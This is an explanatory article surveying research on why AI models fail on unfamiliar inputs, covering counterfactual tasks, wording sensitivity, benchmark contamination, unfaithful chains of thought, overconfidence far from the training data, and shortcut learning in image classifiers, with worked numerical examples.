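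With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose sharply to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Much of the original drop therefore came from the model not using a procedure that it could carry out once it was given examples. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed version. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

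PaLM-2 was an exception to the general pattern, placing objects correctly 84% of the time on the usual map and 91% of the time on the map turned by 180°. Some programming libraries draw with an inverted vertical axis, so which conventions are common in the training data may differ between models.

All four models in the study date from 2023, so the scores are not evidence about the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write much longer chains of thought before answering.

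### Common and rare answers

The difference between bases 8 and 9 suggests that accuracy depends on how common a task is in the training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Embers of Autoregression*, arguing that a model's abilities reflect its training task of predicting the next word of mostly internet text. They predict that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

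Researchers can use simple ciphers to vary how common a task is without making it harder. Rot-13, which is popular on internet forums, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so A becomes N. Rot-2 shifts each letter by two places and is much rarer, but decoding it takes the same kind of steps. A program that decodes one can decode the other after a single number is changed, but language models do better on rot-13.

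Bayes' rule shows why the likelihood of the answer can matter. When a model decodes a ciphertext x, the probability that it should give to a candidate message y is

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y)

The first factor is how well the message fits the ciphertext, and the second is how likely the message is as ordinary text. If the model applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong message and the second makes no difference. Suppose instead that the model applies it imperfectly, giving a fit of 0.9 to the correct message, "the cat sat on the map", and 0.1 to "the cat sat on the mat". If the second sentence is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, their relative weights are 0.9 and 2.0 (0.1 × 20), and the model will prefer the wrong answer by about two to one.

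Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in logic problems. Deductive validity doesn't depend on whether the premises or conclusion are true in the real world, but models were more often correct when the premises were true and when the right answer matched the model's prior about the conclusion.

An effect of probability does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule, since a person decoding a message would also find familiar sentences easier. Favouring likely text is sensible when the input may contain typing errors, but it is a fault when the user wants an exact answer to an unusual problem. The size of the effect probably depends on how reliably a model carries out the steps, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to its size in current models.

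### Rewording the question

Other tests keep the task the same and change only how the question is presented. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered well-known tests with typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks, irrelevant phrases and paraphrases. They checked samples of the changed questions with a language model, and also used human annotators for the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed question still contained all the information needed to answer it.

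The table shows how many percentage points four models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group.

| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Extra characters around the question | Added phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
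| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Leading models of 2025 were still sensitive to wording. Changing words in the questions reduced the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 about as much as that of far smaller models. A single change of wording also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a narrow lead on a public test may depend on how the test's makers formatted the questions.

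Taking the most damaging change exaggerates the typical loss, just as taking the lowest of several group accuracies does. If five changes have no effect but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest score will still average 1.7 points too low. The smallest figures in the table could therefore be mostly due to chance, but the larger ones are too big to explain this way.

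Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. They mark each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of these marks into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the same question getting different marks under different wordings. The score is the share of the total variance that is due to wording. Suppose a model always gets one question right, always gets another wrong, and gets a third right under half of the wordings. The total variance is 1/4 and the part due to wording is 1/12, so the score is 1/3.

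By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the share is hard to compare between models of different ability. Suppose two models each have five questions out of 100 on which the answer depends on the wording, and get those right half the time. If the first model is always right on the other 95, wording accounts for 51% of its variance. If the second is always right on 55 and always wrong on 40, wording accounts for only 5%.

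Chain-of-thought reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of word-level change, from 2.79 to 2.38 points, although it corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. The changes also made the written reasoning worse, and better reasoning correlated with higher accuracy. This suggests that reasoning helps when the model interprets the question correctly at the start, and helps less when a garbled word makes it misread the question from the first step. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, so its losses don't show how robust it would be with more thinking.

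### Writing new problems

A direct way to avoid contamination is to write new problems after a model's training data ends. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite GSM1K, a set from 2024 that imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K and whose creators have kept it private. If a model has memorised a share m of the old test and has an accuracy of a on everything else, its score on the old test is

m + (1 − m) · a

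Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the problems in an old benchmark and can solve 70% of the rest. It will score 76% on the old benchmark but should score 70% on equally hard new problems. The 6-point gap measures how much contamination raised the old score.

But the new problems may not be equally hard. Researchers can check this with models trained before either test existed. If such a model scores 60% on the old test and 57% on the new one, the new test is probably a little harder. If a later model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one, the difference in difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, and contamination becomes a plausible cause.

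New problems also stay new only until developers train on them. A recent date doesn't rule out domain contamination either, since a new word problem about kiwis may closely resemble thousands in the training text. A model that solves it has not merely memorised the answer, but it may still fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem. New problems are therefore better for detecting memorised answers than for measuring brittleness.

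### Designing a sound test

A test of brittleness needs a changed task that is about as hard for people as the original, and researchers can confirm this only by testing people. If many people also subtract the small kiwis in the question about Oliver, that question is a poor test of reasoning.

The test also needs a comprehension control like the one for base 9. For problems with irrelevant clauses, a researcher could separately ask the model whether small kiwis count towards the total. If the model answers yes, subtracting them is a real error, but if it answers no, it has interpreted the question differently from the researcher.

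Researchers should ask a model each question several times, because many models give different answers to the same prompt. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this check for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When the prompt was identical both times, the scores were between 93.4 and 96.4, not 100. Without such a baseline, a researcher who rewords a question would attribute to the new wording changes that also occur when the prompt stays the same.

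The error bars should reflect that the original and changed questions come in pairs. Suppose that among 500 pairs, a model gets only the original right in 40 and only the changed version right in 20. The drop is 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. The error bars must also allow for questions that share a template. If the correlation between a model's results on two variants of a template is 0.4, then 5,000 variants made from 100 templates are worth only

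5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.4) ≈ 243

independent questions. Adding more variants of the same templates can never raise this number above 250, whereas adding new templates can.

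## Why can a fluent or confident answer hide a failure?

A language model trains on far more examples of how people word answers than of any particular fact or method, so on an unfamiliar question the wording usually stays good while the content gets worse. A network computes its confidence from the same activations as its answer, so an input that leads to a wrong answer can also lead to high confidence in it.

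### Why form and correctness come apart

Pretraining rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the word that comes next. Suppose a million sentences in the training text have the form "X was born in Y". All of them teach the model to end with a place name, but perhaps only one gives the birthplace of a certain minor poet. If the model hasn't learned that fact, it minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability over the birthplaces of similar people, in proportion to how common each place is. It will complete the sentence with a real town, usually the wrong one. "I don't know" gets little probability because biographies rarely contain it.

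Developers can later train a model to admit ignorance, but the result depends on how they score answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then raises the average score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c = 3. When c = 0, as on a test that counts only right answers, a guess never scores worse than no answer, so training on such a test teaches the model to guess.

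Fluency helps a reader spot errors only if wrong answers are fluent less often than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and 99% of its right answers are fluent. If half of its wrong answers are fluent too, a fluent answer is right about 75% of the time. If 98% of its wrong answers are fluent, a fluent answer is right about 60% of the time, almost the same as the model's overall accuracy.

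### Right answers with wrong steps

Readers might hope to catch errors by checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested how consistent the steps are with the answer. Their artificial task, DataAlchemy, applies two main operations to strings of letters. One is a rotation that uses the rot-13 cipher, and the other is a shift that moves the first letter to the end.

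Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. Shifting first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. The order changes the intermediate string but not the answer. In some tests, Zhao and colleagues also used a third operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter. They trained small language models from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. The table shows how often the steps and the answers were exactly right.

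| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs of rotation and shift except the tested one | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All pairs of rotation and shift except the tested one | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift, reverse | Reverse, shift | 0% | 0% |
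| All pairs of shift and reversal except the tested one | Reverse, reverse | 100% | 9.2% |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the operations in the order they had trained on, and their answers were right only because order doesn't affect the result there. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models could follow both orders. With reversal, where order does matter, using the trained order gave no correct answers.

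The model can get perfect steps and wrong answers because a two-step problem has only one intermediate string, so "correct steps" means little more than that the model got the first operation right. It then got the second wrong, apparently by applying the operation that had always followed the first one in training. The 0.01% of correct answers fits this explanation. Rotating and shifting a four-letter string give the same result only if the string alternates between two letters 13 places apart, as ANAN does. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible ones, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

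The training data made this mistake easy to learn. If they contain every pair except a double shift, then a rotation follows every initial shift. The rule "after a shift, rotate" and the intended rule, "apply the operation named", both fit these data perfectly. The models learned the first rule, a shortcut that caused no errors during training. With dozens of operations in many different pairs, such a shortcut would often fail during training.

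The double reversal doesn't quite fit this explanation. A model that shifted instead of reversing at the second step would still be right whenever two particular letters match, which happens in 1 of 26 strings (3.8%). The models were right 9.2% of the time, so they probably sometimes did something other than copy the training pattern.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a small amount of data with the missing combination. A share of 0.015% was generally enough for the models to recover quickly. For scale, 0.015% of all four-letter strings is about 69 strings. The models can't have memorized the answers from so few examples, so they must have reused much of what they had already learned. Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning a patch because it fixes only the combinations someone thought to include. That is a fair warning for users, but the quick recovery also suggests that the models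 mainly lacked the right rule for choosing the operation, rather than the ability to carry it out.

### Changes of length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem and none with two, three, five or six letters. When one model had to rotate and then shift the five letters IGLLQ, it answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. It dropped the D to produce a plausible string of four letters, the length it had trained on. Training on text of varied lengths helped.

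The number of steps had a similar effect. A model trained only on two-step problems wrote extra text even when the problem needed one step. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step problems. Both solved all new two-step problems, but no one-step problems and at most 0.26% of three-step ones.

To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. With 5% noise, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, and Qwen3-14B's fell to 10%. At 30% noise, both were at about 1% or below. Part of this drop is not brittleness, because replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information the answer depends on. Noise in the letters and the names of operations lowered accuracy more than noise in the rest of the question, as one would expect if lost information were part of the cause.

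Some of the other tests were also impossible to pass by reasoning alone. In the most extreme one, models trained only on double rotations had to perform double shifts. Nothing in their training data showed what the shift operation's name meant, so a person with the same data could not have known either. The tests in which the models had seen both operations, but not the tested pair, are better evidence of a failure to generalise.

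### Do the results apply to larger models?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The current version of the study partly addresses this by including models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two larger fine-tuned models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Size alone did not fix the problem, since on unseen pairs of familiar operations LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

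The training was still very narrow. The two pretrained models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps, with 128 examples per step, or about 3 million examples of a single kind of puzzle. Such training could teach even a capable model to ignore the parts of a question that never change. A fairer test of what these models can do would skip the fine-tuning, explain both operations in the prompt, and ask for a new combination.

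Another of Goedecke's objections is that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas he argues that reasoning involves choosing between approaches and backing out of wrong ones. DataAlchemy's solutions are too short for that, so the study can't show how well a model recovers from a mistake. But reasoning about harder problems still requires carrying out instructions correctly, which the experiment does test. He also points out that the study doesn't compare models with people, who often reason badly outside their own fields. A person who understood both operations would presumably manage two shifts in a row, but nobody tested this.

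### The theorem behind the claim

Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem as the foundation for their view that reasoning works only near the training data. Let B be the largest possible loss, d the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and n the number of training examples. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · d + B · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

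This upper bound limits how bad performance can get. It doesn't imply that performance must fall under a shift, because a model that is perfect on every distribution also satisfies it.

When d is 1/2 or more, the middle term alone is at least B, so the bound rules nothing out. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B, but even without it the bound would rule nothing out at d = 1.) In the tests on unseen pairs and lengths, the test problems had probability zero in training, so d was exactly 1, and the theorem can't be used to predict the study's most striking results.

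The proof also has a gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training examples, which is valid only for a model chosen before the examples were drawn, but a trained model depends on them. For example, a lookup table that stores 10,000 training answers and gives a wrong answer to everything else has zero training loss. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and no shift, the theorem bounds its test loss at 0.012, but its actual test loss is close to 1 if new inputs rarely repeat old ones. Measuring the loss on separate examples or adding a term for the flexibility of the model class could repair the proof.

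According to a second theorem in the study, the probability of success must fall exponentially as a task becomes more novel. But the proof assumes this decline, since it takes each new element to multiply the probability of success by a factor below 1. In the theorem, the decline begins above a positive threshold of novelty. The proof gives this threshold as ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the probability of success on familiar tasks and κ is positive. Since π₀ is at most 1, the threshold can't be positive. The case for a "brittle mirage" therefore rests on the experiments.

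### How reasoning steps can help and mislead

Reasoning in steps can, in principle, let a model solve problems outside its training distribution. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. The question 7 × 26 is out of distribution for this model, but it can still work out the answer through steps that are each in distribution: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182.

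Zhang and colleagues split the expected error of such a chain into two parts:

reasoning risk ≤ trajectory-mismatch risk + oracle-trajectory risk

The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's expected error on the last question if all earlier steps are correct. It is small when the steps turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The trajectory-mismatch risk comes from earlier mistakes that lead the model to a different last question. In DataAlchemy's tests on a double shift, the models got the first step right and the last one wrong, so the error falls under the oracle-trajectory risk. The models had not learned to treat "shift this string" as a familiar question when it came after another shift.

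Mistakes made early in a solution can be harder for a reader to see. If a model writes 7 × 6 = 48, it may then add 140 and 48 correctly and answer 188. Every later line follows from the one before, so the whole solution looks careful. Zhang and colleagues prove that such errors can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to the last. If each of ten steps adds an error of 0.01, the final error is about 0.02 when each step passes on half of the error it receives, 0.10 when it passes on all of it, and 10.23 when it doubles it.

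The written steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of leading open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A sensible chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model used a sensible method, and an answer can be correct even when the written steps are flawed.

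It is unclear how far these findings apply to the newest models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't easily check.

### Good definitions and bad examples

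Outside step-by-step reasoning, too, a model can explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* uses a theory of exams to explain how a model can answer test questions correctly and still misunderstand a concept. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same error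 in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f*. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, an exam designed for people may fail to detect those misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones, or edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The paper reports the classification failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores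 1.

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, did not stand out. It failed on 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 23% and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven models are from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may fail less often.

One likely reason for the gap is that textbooks and websites repeat the definition of a sonnet or a Nash equilibrium thousands of times in similar words, while applying it to a new case requires text that nobody has written before. The study did not measure how often the definitions appear in training data, so this is a conjecture.

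It is also unclear how much people would differ from the models. The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it both defined the concept and answered some classification questions correctly. Its success on further questions improved only modestly. But they did not give the tasks to people who could define the concepts. Some labels are also open to dispute, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

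A second, automated procedure has a model write new questions on a topic, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also has the model write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Mancoridis and colleagues count each unexpected grade as a misunderstanding. About 31% of the grades were unexpected, which they again double to report a rate of 0.62. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as wrong.

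They describe the rate as a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the rate could also be too high, because it counts careless slips as misunderstandings, and a model that fails to write a wrong answer on request may still understand the topic. The models ranked quite differently on a simpler test, in which they judged whether their own examples fitted a concept. Gemini 2.0 did well on this test (0.09, where lower is better) but worst on the automated procedure (0.86), while Claude 3.5 did badly on the test (0.61) but best on the procedure (0.36). The two measures probably capture different weaknesses, so neither is a pure measure of understanding.

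### Confidence far from the training data

An image classifier usually gives a numerical confidence with each label. Its last layer computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the largest is the confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%.

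A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. A classifier that is calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on unfamiliar data. Suppose its average confidence and accuracy are both 90% on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images its confidence is 80% and its accuracy 60%. Its confidence has fallen, as it should, but only a third as much as its accuracy. The tests by Yu and colleagues showed that how well confidence tracks accuracy depends on the type of shift.

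In extreme cases, confidence rises as inputs become less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

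Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left, and because there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. There, the gap between the top two logits has the form gα + h, which grows without limit for almost every direction. If h is zero and the gap is 2 at some point on this part of the ray, the gap is 10 at five times the distance from the origin. The confidence rises from 88% to over 99.99%, even though scaling the input has added no evidence.

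Dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, doesn't solve this problem, although it is a common way to reduce overconfidence. With a temperature of 5, the input only has to move further along the ray to reach the same confidence. The problem does depend on the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that networks whose units respond only near stored training points give almost equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from all of those points.

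The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values can't grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test set, where its accuracy was 91%. On pictures of house numbers, its average confidence was still 80%, although none of its ten classes is a number. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept 78% of the house numbers. These tests use unfamiliar classes, so they measure OOD detection more than brittleness, but they show that high confidence is poor evidence that an input is familiar.

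Training can lower a network's confidence on some unfamiliar images while leaving it high on others. Hein and colleagues trained the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. But its confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other objects, stayed at 76%.

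*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. A language model that names a common birthplace for an unknown poet makes a similar guess.

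Hein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the tendency towards a constant prediction. The theorem describes what eventually happens along a ray, while the tendency has been observed across many shifts but isn't guaranteed for any particular one. An unfamiliar image might activate a network's learned features only weakly, so the constants in its last layer would determine its answer. Confidence on house numbers moved only part of the way towards a constant prediction. It fell from 95% to 80%, while the best constant prediction for ten equally common classes would have a confidence of only 10%.

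Even a network that falls back completely on a constant guess can still be highly confident. If 99% of the scans in a hospital's training data are healthy, the best guess that ignores the scan itself is "healthy" with 99% confidence. A network that gives this answer for scans from an unfamiliar machine will miss tumours with 99% confidence, and its average accuracy will hardly change if tumours are equally rare in those scans.

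### Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Language models can also state their confidence in words, for example by writing that they are 90% sure. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, describe such statements as often unstable and poorly calibrated. Their method instead calculates uncertainty from the activations just before a model's output, treating each activation as evidence for or against each possible output.

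This gives two scores, conflict and ignorance. Conflict is high when there is strong evidence both for and against the same outputs. Ignorance is high when there is too little evidence to exclude outputs. If the evidence against an output has total weight w, the share of belief left uncommitted is exp(−w). A weight of 3 leaves 5% uncommitted, and 0.5 leaves 61%. The ignorance score is the sum of these shares over the possible outputs.

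In tests on four open vision-language models, failures on out-of-distribution images were associated with high ignorance scores, while hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that were not in the picture, were associated with high conflict scores. The scores also detected failures better than earlier methods, with average relative improvements of 10.4% for conflict and 7.5% for ignorance. A model's activations can therefore contain a usable sign that an input is unfamiliar, even if its written answer doesn't show it. But people who use a commercial model through its website see only the text, so they can't compute these scores.

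These experiments do not show whether a model's stated confidence falls when a question is unfamiliar. A direct test could compare its stated confidence on pairs of tasks, such as addition in base 10 and in base 9. If the model's accuracy is about 60 points lower in base 9, as GPT-4's was in 2023, its average stated confidence should also be about 60 points lower.

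## What do networks learn in place of the intended rule?

Networks that fail under a shift have often learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works only on in-distribution (ID) data, unlike the intended rule, which also works out of distribution.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. Shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have separated the training images, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended feature. In a real application,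 a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### Shape and texture

The best-known test for a shortcut in image models is the cue-conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the local patterns of another, to give objects the wrong texture, for example by putting elephant skin on a cat. They made 1,280 images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four test networks had classified correctly.

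Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Networks can use this shortcut on ImageNet itself. A network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and so can't relate distant parts of an object, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%, which shows that its architecture had not prevented it from using shape. It also classified images more accurately under almost every distortion they tried except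 blur.

Later work has questioned how well the experiment measures shape and texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also considers only the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed all thousand ImageNet classes, CNNs named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the usual scoring. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with only the 16 categories.

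The texture also fills the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylised images did. The networks had not changed, so part of the original score reflected how the researchers made the pictures.

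In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed surfaces but preserved edges, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% with the 6 × 6 grid, so the architecture doesn't fix this reliance either.

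Their title is a little too strong. At a nearly identical setting, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture by their own measure, and shuffling adds edges that no training photograph contains. The experiments consistently show that older CNNs depended on small-scale detail far more than people do. Whether this detail counts as texture or local shape depends partly on how those terms are defined.

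Newer models have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured 53% to 74% for vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 that answered multiple-choice questions about the cue-conflict images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and slowly became clear, roughly as an infant's vision does. This raised its shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%. A milder version of the training gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%).

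A network with a high shape bias may not recognise an object's overall form. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a larger shape. Their most shape-biased network identified the shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15.2% for GPT-4o. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3%, although such networks score high on the cue-conflict test.

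### A shortcut with known group sizes

The task in the Waterbirds dataset is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so the strength of its shortcut is known exactly.

| Group | Training images | Share | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
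| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Right |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it gets every waterbird on land wrong. A classifier that uses only the bird and is right 93% of the time in every group would have lower average accuracy, so a developer who compared the two on ID data would choose the background classifier.

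Training tends to make the same choice even when both features predict the label equally well. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a linear classifier's score is the sum of two weighted features, and that the background feature has size 3 and the bird feature size 1. In training, both always point to the right answer. If m is the score in favour of that answer, each step under the usual logistic loss changes the weights in proportion to

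3 / (1 + eᵐ) for the background, and 1 / (1 + eᵐ) for the bird

If both weights start at zero, the background's weight is always three times the bird's. Because the background feature is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the score. For a waterbird on land, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the larger background contribution determines the classification. The shared factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) also falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5, so once the background is enough to classify an image confidently, further training on that image barely changes the bird's weight.

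The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds encourage the network to classify by the bird. But a large network can also lower its loss on them by memorising incidental details of each picture, much as the networks in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments memorised wrong labels.

A feature can also be easier for a deep network to learn because it needs a simpler boundary. Shah and colleagues (2020) studied this with artificial data. One coordinate separated the classes with a single cut, while along others the classes alternated in bands and took several cuts to separate. The networks relied almost entirely on the single-cut coordinate, although the banded ones were also sufficient. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is often useful because a simple rule is less likely than a complicated one to fit the training data by chance. It does harm when the simplest predictive feature isn't the intended one.

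### Is the intended feature absent or unused?

A network that classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird may lack usable information about the bird in its representation, or its last layer may give that information too little weight. A new last layer would fix the second problem, but the first would require new features.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues studied in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), can distinguish the two. Suppose the representation has a background feature b, which is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a bird feature s, which is usually +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. After ordinary training, the last layer computes 3b + s, where a positive score means "waterbird". A typical waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird.

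The researcher freezes every layer except the last, collects a balanced set with, say, 100 images from each of the four groups, and trains a new last layer on the frozen activations for these images. In this set, half the birds of each kind are on water, so b no longer predicts the label and its weight falls to about zero. The new score might be 2s, which is +2 for the same waterbird.

If s is right for 90% of the birds in each group, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy on the original mixture falls from 95% to 90%. If the representation held no information about the bird, the new layer could reach at most 50% accuracy on the balanced groups.

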